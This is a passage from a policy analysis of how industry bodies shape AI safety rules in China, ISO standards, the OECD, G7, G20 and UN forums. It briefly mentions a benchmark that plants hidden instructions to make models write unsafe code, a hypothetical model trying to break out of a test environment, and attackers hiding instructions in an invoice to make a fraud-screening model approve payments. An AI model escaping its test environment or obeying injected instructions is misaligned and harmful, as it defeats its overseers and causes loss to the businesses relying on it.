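The AIIA's best-known safety document is a voluntary code. Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) at the outset, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It contains six promises:

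- Appoint a person responsible for AI safety, assess risks and set "realistic" limits on them, including for openly released models.
- Have specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses before each release or update, a practice known as red-teaming.
- Protect training data from tampering, and encrypt and restrict access to users' data.
- Test the security of the underlying hardware and software, and prepare for incidents.
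- Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it poses.
- Research the risks of newer systems, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The code sets no numerical limit, deadline or penalty. It leaves each company to decide which risks are acceptable.

Singer compares the Chinese code with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and developers agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both call for red-teaming, openness about a model's limits and internal safety structures, sometimes in identical words. The Chinese code goes further on data and infrastructure security, but it has no equivalent to the red lines at the centre of the Seoul text. These are levels of risk that a developer must not let a model exceed, along with what the developer will do if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while Beijing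 was trying to reassure the technology industry after an earlier crackdown.

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed at Seoul, so the AIIA's code brought sixteen more developers into similar promises. On paper, the code also went further than Chinese law on red-teaming. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that China's rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The generative AI standard does require test questions, but mostly about content.

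China Media Project doubts that foreign readers understand the code correctly. Ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the generative AI standards, so it concludes that the companies probably understood "safety" in the same political sense as those standards. This is a fair warning about the word, but the code also includes defences against data tampering and penetration tests of servers, which are ordinary engineering measures that would protect users under any government.

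### What the July 2025 framework changed

On 26 July 2025, CAICT released a new version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. They worked as part of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is a network of universities and state-backed institutes rather than a business association.

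According to the full text that Secrss republished, the framework keeps the first five promises almost unchanged. The sixth now commits participants to assess how people might misuse advanced AI and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. The framework adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, under which participants would share experience in identifying and preventing risks.

The 2025 version of the sixth promise also omits bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which the 2024 version had named as risks to assess. The framework broadened the duty on misuse but dropped the code's only explicit reference to AI that people cannot control. CAICT presented the change as an addition on frontier risks and did not explain the omission. The drafters may have meant the general reference to frontier risks to cover the omitted risks.

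AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the framework as slightly expanded and notes that some important companies, including DeepSeek, were absent from the second round. It adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

Defenders of the framework reply that DeepSeek did not miss a second round of signing, because the framework was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign. They add that DeepSeek had disclosed that same month how it was carrying out the original code. The published text partly supports them, since it says that members of the network launched the framework and lists no companies as signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had abandoned its promises. Yet the text reads more like a set of promises than a work plan, and it calls itself a code of conduct.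 If no company signed it, its additions on misuse and cooperation bound no company, even morally.

### What companies have disclosed since

CAICT reported in January 2026 that 22 companies had signed the original code. In July 2025, 18 of them disclosed 43 examples of their practices, which the AIIA put on a website. The examples cover safety teams, risk limits, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. They average between two and three per company for a code with six promises, but CAICT calls them typical practices, so companies may have submitted more.

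The disclosures came within eight months of the signing, which is better than no follow-up. But companies chose what to disclose, and the AIIA did not yet have a system for checking their claims. CAICT itself wrote that industry could in future use tests, controlled trials and outside partners to verify that the disclosures were true and the measures worked.

CAICT does run tests of its own. With the AIIA and more than 30 organisations it built a benchmark that uses over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. One part asks models to write code in realistic projects while hidden instructions try to make the code unsafe. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which ChinAI summarises:

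| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The industry body published a table in which most models carry a medium or high risk, which suggests it does not exist only to flatter its members. But CAICT anonymised most of the results in its wider reporting, so customers often cannot tell which product failed. The alliance's secretariat also depends on the cooperation of the companies it tests. Companies may well cooperate more readily when bad results are anonymous, but anonymity removes the public pressure that a named result would create.

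In February 2026 the AIIA released a second version of the benchmark, which has a separate section on frontier risks. CAICT then invited companies to enter their models for assessments in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. Entry was voluntary, so a company with a dangerous model could decline to take part.

Evidence from outside the alliance was still mixed in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, so poor safety practice is not limited to companies that signed the Chinese code. At the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules and gave almost no priority to loss of control. His co-author Triolo saw a marked change in Chinese thinking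 since 2025, especially at institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both could be right, since Triolo wrote mainly about research institutes and Graylin about companies. If so, the AIIA's code has so far changed developers' priorities less than the CAC's filing requirement, which can keep a model off the market.

### The generative AI measures, draft against final text

Chinese companies' influence on binding rules is easiest to examine in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

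Sun and Zeng analysed both texts, and the main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Accuracy of output | All content must be "true and accurate" | Work to increase accuracy and reliability; be more transparent |
| Illegal content | Filter it and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month limit |
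| Security assessment | Every public service | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Use within an organisation | Unclear | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
| Inspections | Describe data, annotation and algorithms | Shorter list, but companies must also supply technical and data support |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension, with no fine of the measures' own |

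Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) adds that the CAC dropped a ban on profiling users and a duty to check their real names. Dropping the ban weakened users' privacy, though dropping the identity check from this text may have strengthened it.

The final text replaced the duty to guarantee accuracy with a duty to take effective measures to improve it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on ten million web pages, and a few thousand contain false medical advice. The developer would have broken the draft rule, but it complies with the final text if it took effective measures, such as filtering out websites known for bad advice. The same change applies to the chatbot's answers. Language models sometimes invent facts, and no developer knew how to prevent this completely, so the draft would have made every public chatbot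 unlawful if officials had enforced it literally.

The final duty is therefore weaker but more realistic. It is also vague, since the measures do not specify which steps are effective. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a later draft standard, from October 2023, would have required that less than 4 per cent of each training dataset be objectionable and that over 90 per cent of answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. These limits make it easier to inspect a model for forbidden content, but they do not measure whether its medical advice is true.

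Regulators also applied the rules more strictly than the final text suggests. The final measures narrowed security assessments to services that could influence public opinion. But during 2023 officials began to withhold acceptance of companies' filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which turned a registration system into something close to a licence.

Other changes require companies to sign service agreements with registered users and extend the measures to foreign services that people in China can use. A new article supports cooperation among industry associations, companies and research institutes on innovation and risk prevention, so the regulation itself gives associations a role.

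### Who asked for the changes?

Industry objected publicly while China's generative AI rules were still in draft. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023), written at that stage, reported that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could meet the duty to ensure that training data from the open internet was true. The final text relaxed that duty. Sun and Zeng's later comparison, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, says that several significant changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts. It names Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes affiliated with ministries such as MIIT.

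This shows that companies got much of what they wanted, but it is only moderate evidence that they caused the change. Sun and Zeng worked from public statements, not from the comments companies submitted. They also do not credit the AIIA or any other association. They do not name the institutes that gave feedback, though CAICT may be one of them because it belongs to MIIT.

Seven scholars made the request that most closely matches one of the changes. They proposed limiting security assessments to services that could actually influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the final measures included this limit. Zhang Linghan has also described in an interview how experts shaped the amendments, according to ChinAI. Companies no doubt welcomed the narrower assessment too, but an analyst who read only industry's statements would credit companies with a change that academics had proposed in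 nearly the same terms.

Other government agencies may also explain the changes between the draft and the final text. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six more agencies joined it in issuing the final version (Cai and Zhu, 2023, *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services*). They included MIIT, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, all of which are tasked with promoting AI. The final version added three articles that encourage innovation and call for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. A ministry responsible for industrial growth would want such articles even if no company had asked for them.

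The CAC gave its internal approval on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed. That left little time to weigh many written comments, which suggests that officials already knew the main objections from earlier conversations. But the other agencies may have made further changes after the approval and before July.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang goes further and argues that helping industry was a purpose of the rules from the start. She contends that the measures offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly serve to inform and coordinate the AI industry. On this view, companies did not have to win over a reluctant regulator, because the state had already decided to support them. The strict April draft is hard to reconcile with that argument, unless the CAC and the rest of the government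 wanted different things. The changes between April and July fit that possibility well.

Lobbying, academic advice and pressure from other ministries probably all pushed in the same direction. Companies' technical objections are most likely to have influenced the rules on training data, where CAC officials needed outside expertise to know what was possible. The new articles on innovation seem more likely to have come from the economic ministries.

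### What outsiders can see

A Chinese regulation of this kind goes through several rounds of discussion, and the public sees only one of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a CAC bureau may consult more than a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and companies, and may ask some of them to write parts of the text. The bureau does not always publish their names. The draft goes to other CAC bureaus and then to other ministries before public comment, and ministries discuss it again before the final version.

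Anyone can compare the two published versions, but the comments submitted between them and the ministries' own edits are not public. American agencies leave a record by replying to comments, even if it is a self-serving one. Sun and Zeng had no such record and had to infer what companies had asked for. Drafting lists for standards name the companies that took part, so they are more informative in that respect.

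Officials also deal with large companies directly. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering limits on exports of advanced AI models after meetings with major technology companies. Heads of AI laboratories at the Shanghai conference said they had faced no pressure to stop releasing their models openly. The laboratories may not have heard about the plans, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits may have been narrower than the reports implied. Someone who followed only the AIIA's meetings would not have known about the possible limits.

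Foreign chambers may offer a better test of influence than the AIIA, because they put requests in writing and no Chinese ministry runs their secretariats. A suitable case is the CAC's rules on human-like AI services, which cover companion chatbots. A draft was open for comment in January 2026, and the rules took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Chinese providers of companion chatbots had an interest in the same rules, so a general relaxation would be weak evidence of a chamber's influence, even if its letter had requested one. The best evidence would be the adoption of requested changes that mattered only to foreign companies, such as the treatment of a multinational's internal tools or of data held abroad.

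Industry groups' next opportunity to shape the rules may be much larger. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up work on a national AI law, which would go through the legislature and not only the Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries.

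## What do business bodies do in international standards and policy forums?

Employees of Chinese, American and European companies work together to help draft international AI standards in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee run by two Geneva bodies, ISO and IEC. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organisations. At the OECD, G7, G20 and UN, governments and officials control the texts, and business bodies mostly comment.

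### How SC 42 works

SC 42 first met in April 2018. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired it from the start, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027. The American standards body ANSI provides the secretariat. An archived ISO page from December 2020 lists 31 participating countries, 16 observers and six published standards. ISO now links 59 of the committee's standards to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so its output has grown roughly tenfold.

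Each participating country has one vote in SC 42, so Ireland's vote counts as much as China's. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a simple majority of the participating members that vote decides unless the rules specify otherwise. European standards bodies also take population into account when counting votes.

Working groups of experts draft the standards. Of the 17 officer posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed in November 2024, the United States and Japan held three each, Ireland and the United Kingdom two each, and China one. The list gives each officer's national body but not their employer, so we can't tell from it how many work for companies.

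### Who fills the delegations

National bodies choose their delegates in different ways. In the United States, a technical advisory group settles the country's position on the work of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists INCITS, a standards organisation, as the group's administrator, with a contact address at ITI, the technology trade association that co-organised the 2024 letter on the AI Safety Institute. The group's members decide the position, but a trade association's office runs the meetings and ballots that produce the American vote.

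China's member of SC 42 is a state agency, the Standardization Administration, so Chinese companies take part through the government. At the February 2026 meeting of the country's AI industry alliance, the AIIA, an industry ministry official called for the alliance to engage more with the UN, BRICS and ASEAN, SESEC reported.

Germany, France and other European countries have separate delegations and votes at ISO and IEC, and a multinational can join several national committees, as it can for JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC often adopt the international texts as European ones. Of the 11 AI documents they had published by May 2025, eight came from ISO and IEC, according to the list in ETUC's newsletter.

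Associations can also join SC 42 directly as liaisons, which see documents and contribute to drafts but do not vote. ISO lists 29 liaison organisations, up from 21 in November 2024. They include MedTech Europe, which represents medical technology associations; the Cloud Security Alliance; the TIC Council, whose members sell testing, inspection and certification; and Small Business Standards. ETUC, Consumers International and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law are also liaisons.

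Unions and consumer groups formally have the same access as trade associations, but companies have a second route because their employees also sit in the national delegations that vote. Travel costs also favour companies, since the committee has met in Tokyo, Berlin and Delhi.

### How the committee made ISO/IEC 42001

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Work on it began in October 2019, when SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea. In April 2020 the committee approved a study justifying the project, and that October it approved the project plan. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

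In April 2022, while it was drafting ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 accepted IIOC, an association of certification bodies, as a liaison. Six months later SC 42 agreed to ballot a new project on requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ETUC reported that by June 2025 members had approved that text, ISO/IEC 42006, and had started a guide to help small firms apply 42001. Certifiers gain business from a standard that companies can be certified against, but this sequence does not show that IIOC proposed the project.

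ISO, like CEN and CENELEC, keeps working documents from outsiders. A Microsoft employee edited ISO 42001, but without the drafts and comments, nobody outside the committee can show that a company or association made a particular clause weaker or stronger.

ISO/IEC 42001 asks a company to do the following:

- Decide which of its AI activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible.
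- Set its own criteria for acceptable risk, then assess and treat the risks.
- Assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.
- Compare its safeguards with a list in the standard's annex, and justify any it leaves out.
- Monitor the results, carry out internal audits, have senior management review the system, and correct failures.

An outside auditor can then certify that the company does these things. The standard's definition of risk centres on the organisation, which was one reason the European Commission found the standard unsuitable for the AI Act, but the impact assessment does address harm to the public.

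### Certifying a process and testing a product

A management system certificate applies to the company, not to the products it sells. A product test might find, for example, that a chatbot for questions about medicine doses recommends a dangerous dose in 30 of 1,000 answers.

An auditor checking the firm's management system would look for evidence that the firm had identified wrong doses as a risk, set a limit, run tests and acted on the results. If the firm had set its limit at 5 per cent, the chatbot would be within it. The auditor might question such a lax limit, but the standard contains no figure to enforce. Under a product standard with a limit of 1 per cent, the chatbot would fail no matter how good the firm's paperwork was.

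Process certification has advantages. Developers update models often, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next. Good management can also catch problems that appear only after release, such as patients using a chatbot in ways nobody tested. It is also hard to write a single limit for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

ISO/IEC 42001 has other advantages that matter more to companies than to the public. One certificate can cover many products and impress customers in many countries. The company sets its own limits, does not have to publish test results, and can keep its certificate even if a product performs badly. This helps explain why the US Chamber of Commerce, in its comments to NIST, recommended building on the standard. In comments to the UN on 30 April 2026, CCIA (2026) similarly asked for risk-based frameworks built on voluntary, industry-led international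 standards, and warned against "rigid, prescriptive approaches".

Associations tend to have this preference, but they do not oppose all product testing. SC 42 has published methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks and is working on benchmarks for the quality of AI systems. These standards describe how to measure a product, and they become safety requirements only when a law, a customer or another standard sets a limit.

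### What formal standing business has in the policy forums

| Forum | Business | Unions and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Business at OECD is a recognised stakeholder | TUAC (unions) and OECD Watch (NGOs) have similar recognition |
| G7 | No seat among governments; companies helped design the Hiroshima reporting framework | One AI safety non-profit helped design it |
| G20 | B20 is an official engagement group | L20 (labour) and C20 (civil society) are too |
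| AI summits | By the host government's invitation | By the host government's invitation |
| UN dialogue | Accreditation and registration | The same |

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a worldwide chamber based in Paris, also has observer status at the UN, which the General Assembly granted it in December 2016.

### The OECD

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, issues voluntary guidance on business conduct that governments borrow from. Three-quarters of its members have some regulation that refers to or draws on its guidelines for multinational companies, according to Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch's *Joint Statement on Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct Stakeholder Engagement* (2025). In that statement, the business, union and civil society bodies jointly asked to attend almost all discussions of the working party responsible for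 those guidelines and to have four weeks to comment on drafts, so business evidently also found its existing access inadequate.

According to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), the working party helped oversee the OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, released at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Under the guidance, companies should put responsible conduct into their policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help remedy damage. The guidance covers developers, companies that use AI, suppliers and investors. In the foreword, OECD (2026) credits an expert group of more than 100 people, along with feedback from business, unions and two civil society bodies.

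The main dispute is over the guidance's lack of a list of AI harms with a recommended response to each. The OECD calls this a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen" and expects each company to identify its own priorities. TUAC, the union body, objected in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that without specific recommendations, workers cannot easily show where a company falls short. It also criticised the guidance for limiting stakeholders to information and consultation, with no part in deciding how to reduce risks.

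OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* was more favourable to the guidance. OECD Watch was also disappointed that risks were missing, but it valued the guidance's emphasis on engaging affected people and on steps that many parallel laws and standards leave out.

Business at OECD's requests fit the final text. Its *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked for risk-based, proportionate and interoperable rules that let organisations tailor their response to actual risks. It also called for shared tools for evaluation and redress, which would give companies more specific guidance. But that paper also dates from February 2026, so it is not evidence of what business asked for while officials were drafting. No public draft contains a list of harms that was later removed, and no public evidence shows that business had one removed. The OECD's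 reason for leaving out a list, that it would date quickly, is plausible, although an updated annex could have solved that problem.

### The G7's Hiroshima framework

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 recommended actions. They then asked the OECD for a way to monitor it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting, which companies answer publicly.

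Individual companies had the best access to the design of the Hiroshima AI Process framework. The OECD paper *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework. Fourteen are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral AI. The others are a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit. The list includes no business associations or trade unions, though the OECD reports that it also took input from civil society and academia.

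Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (14 April 2025), published after the framework's launch, called it a promising potential tool and stressed that companies take part "at the discretion of individual organizations". Participation was already voluntary, so this supported the existing design. A week later, 17 organisations published the first reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the digital policy group CAIDP. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

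The text did change in May 2026, when the OECD released version 2.0 of the framework. The new version reaches more companies, because it has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. It is also simpler, to suit small firms. OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. The wider coverage advances the framework, but the shorter questions may yield less detail. Companies from seven countries tested the new version, so business users probably influenced its format. Business at OECD had asked in February for more help for small firms, but the OECD was already revising the framework by March, and there is no evidence that the request prompted the change.

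The framework's political weight is uncertain. G7 digital ministers welcomed the revision in May, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. A month later, the leaders' texts from the Évian summit left it out, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders also discussed regulation at the summit over lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

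### The G20 and the AI summits

The B20 sends recommendations from business to the G20 governments each year, and the country holding the G20 presidency hosts it. Business at OECD supports the B20's work and held a side event at its 2025 summit in South Africa, according to Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee*. The G20's labour and civil society groups also submit recommendations and have the same formal status, so any advantage business has at the G20 must come from staff, money or contacts.

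The AI summits have no permanent business body. Companies attend as guests, event sponsors or signatories, as developers did when they signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian technology company Infosys co-hosted a session on the Hiroshima framework with the OECD and Japan's communications ministry, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). The session gave Infosys visibility and contacts with officials, but it is not evidence that Infosys or any association affected the summit's declaration.

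### The UN dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum for discussion, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 organisations from business, civil society and elsewhere.

ICC coordinated a joint business statement for the meeting. The version in ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) first calls for governments to invest in energy, connectivity, data and skills, then for proportionate rules, with any specific duty falling on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. Under trust and safety, the sixth of its seven priorities, ICC asked governments to work with business and researchers towards agreed methods of safety testing, disclosure practices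 and ways for users to seek redress.

Another version, marked June 2026 and published by the African technology alliance AFICTA as *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), has no such priority. It also lacks the sentence on who should bear specific duties. Its seventh point is different and asks governments to adopt policies on which data AI agents and other countries may see. If the June text was a draft of ICC's, the business groups added support for safety testing during their own negotiations. But both texts carry the date of the Geneva meeting, so the June text may instead be a variant with AFICTA's own edits.

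Neither version can be shown to have affected the outcome. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence from the co-chairs' summary: AI's promise and risks, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The second closely matches ICC's priorities. But according to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultation before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. Governments therefore had their own reasons to emphasise unequal access.

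The fourth area includes greater coherence among existing initiatives, which resembles CCIA's request that the Dialogue complement other efforts, not duplicate them. The four areas do not mention the voluntary, industry-led standards that CCIA wanted. They also omit stricter proposals from five civil society coalitions, which asked in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) for a precautionary approach, bans on some uses of AI and a basis for binding accountability standards. The four areas do include human rights.

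The coalitions also reported few opportunities to engage directly with governments, and asked for help with visas and better notice of speaking slots. The formal rules were the same for business, and AFICTA's members may have faced the same visa problems as African NGOs. Large companies had another way to reach governments that summer. On 2 July the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched a commission on AI that brings heads of state and government together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It first met in Geneva the day after the Dialogue ended.

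## When do business associations ask for stronger safety rules?

Most of the requests described so far would have loosened safety requirements. Some business groups ask for stricter ones, usually because the rules would help their members as well as the public.

### What a company can gain from a rule

One gain from stronger rules is legal certainty. A developer that cannot predict when a court will hold it liable for a customer's misuse may prefer a fixed duty that it knows how to meet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to join. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

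Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account. Today the pensioner could try to sue the developer, but under Ball's scheme she would probably lose that option if the developer was certified. The scheme improves safety only if the certifiers' requirements prevent more harm than the fear of lawsuits did. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers through lax standards.

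Companies also want people to trust AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI in Healthcare* (2026), government and industry leaders at a Chamber roundtable called for a national framework and for adoption that puts trust first. A hospital gains little from a diagnostic tool that its patients refuse. But companies can also seek trust through advertising, so wanting trust gives them a reason to support rules mainly when people no longer believe their assurances.

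An association may also support a stricter rule if it would cost its members' competitors more. If an outside audit costs $2 million a year, a developer with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.2 per cent of it on the audit, while one with $10 million spends 20 per cent. Stigler expected established firms to welcome regulation for this reason. Such a rule can still improve safety, even if it keeps smaller firms out.

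Other companies have an interest in stronger rules because of what they sell or buy. Firms that test AI earn more when the law requires testing, and firms that use AI want protection from failures in the systems they depend on.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety and intend to contribute. Each of the six companies has one person on the board, and at least four of these people work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million.

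By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page. They cover subjects such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, and how outside assessors should work. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by its founding members and several philanthropists. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academic researchers can use the test too.

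The Forum has not campaigned for binding duties. Its director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific measures, and his written testimony in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) cites a policy against lobbying. The Forum has still answered five federal requests for comment since September 2024. US law does not generally count such responses as lobbying.

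The Frontier Model Forum's views are clearest on incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that any mandatory scheme define reportable incidents narrowly, with input from the companies that would have to report. Developers would share less serious events through voluntary channels. For example, if a model tried to break out of a test environment and the developer's monitoring blocked it, a broad law would require the developer to tell the regulator. Under the Forum's approach, the developer would probably share the near miss voluntarily, if at all.

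The Forum argues that too many reports would hide the serious ones and that companies share less when sharing exposes them to penalties. Both concerns are reasonable, but reports of near misses could also alert a regulator to a danger before anyone is hurt. A narrow reporting duty would be stronger than none but weaker than a broad one. The Forum advises on how to design the duty but does not ask legislators to create it.

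*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends entirely on the definition of a serious incident. The Forum presented the definitions from its brief at a NIST workshop two days after publishing it.

Under the Forum's March 2025 information-sharing agreement, members exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The Forum has since reported that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no examples.

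Members also use the Forum to protect their business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors training models on their outputs. Meserole defends this work on safety grounds, because a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. That risk is real, but the companies would have wanted to stop the copying even without it.

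### Associations of testing companies

Germany's TÜV Association represents companies that inspect cars, lifts and industrial equipment. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, the association called for independent bodies to check high-risk AI systems. The Commission had proposed to let developers assess most stand-alone systems themselves. The association's approach would have required an outside assessor to examine a CV-sorting tool, for example, before an employer could buy it.

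The association's request for wider outside assessment would have strengthened the Act, since an outside assessor may notice a fault that the developer overlooked or hid. It would also have created a large new market for the association's members. The legislators kept self-assessment for most stand-alone systems. Wider outside assessment would have required many more assessors, and the EU already risks a shortage of authorised bodies for medical devices.

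Businesses that profit from testing may not test strictly. When a developer chooses and pays its assessor, an assessor that fails too many products may lose customers. Credit-rating agencies faced this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose bonds they rated paid them. A testing association therefore makes a more convincing case when it also asks for duties on its own members, such as supervision by a public authority or liability for careless certificates.

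### What deployers want from developers

Seven large companies launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November 2026: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They complained in an open letter that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*). The US Chamber and Business Roundtable had already been advising Washington on AI for years, so the companies evidently thought that general federations did not speak well enough for firms that use AI.

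John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using their models. For example, a bank might use a model to screen payments for fraud. If the developer discovers that attackers can make the model approve a payment by hiding instructions in an invoice, it may tell the government but not the bank, which would keep relying on the model. Requiring developers to warn businesses too would make the safety rules stronger, because the bank could add other checks while the developer fixes the fault.

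The government had already begun to address part of the problem. In July, it announced that it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). That would help the bank in this example if it belonged to the group, but it would not cover a model that gives bad answers without having a security flaw.

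Deployers do not want every safety measure. Bailey also worried that a "kill switch" could create new dangers by suddenly shutting down a faulty model that companies have built into critical systems. An airline, for example, might lose a tool that schedules maintenance. This is a good reason to require backup systems and advance warning, but businesses could also use it to argue against letting regulators shut down a dangerous model quickly. The council also hopes to promote AI's benefits to a sceptical public, so it is not simply a counterweight to developers.

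Economic theory gives deployers another reason to want duties on developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts its technology:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The developer chooses how safe and how capable to make the basic technology.
3. The specialist adapts the technology for its own market.

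In this model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no standard. One explanation is that the developer can spend less on safety when it knows the law will make the specialist fill the gap. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance, because each company can rely on the other's contribution.

The result is theoretical and concerns weak standards, so it does not show that existing rules on deployers have backfired. But it is evidence against putting the duties on companies that adapt a model, as Google proposed during the AI Act negotiations. A deployers' association can oppose such a proposal more easily than a general federation can.

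### When a company breaks with the industry's associations

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, although it said it would have preferred a federal law. The endorsement broke with the technology associations that lobbied against the bill, and it is better evidence of a split within the industry than within any one association.

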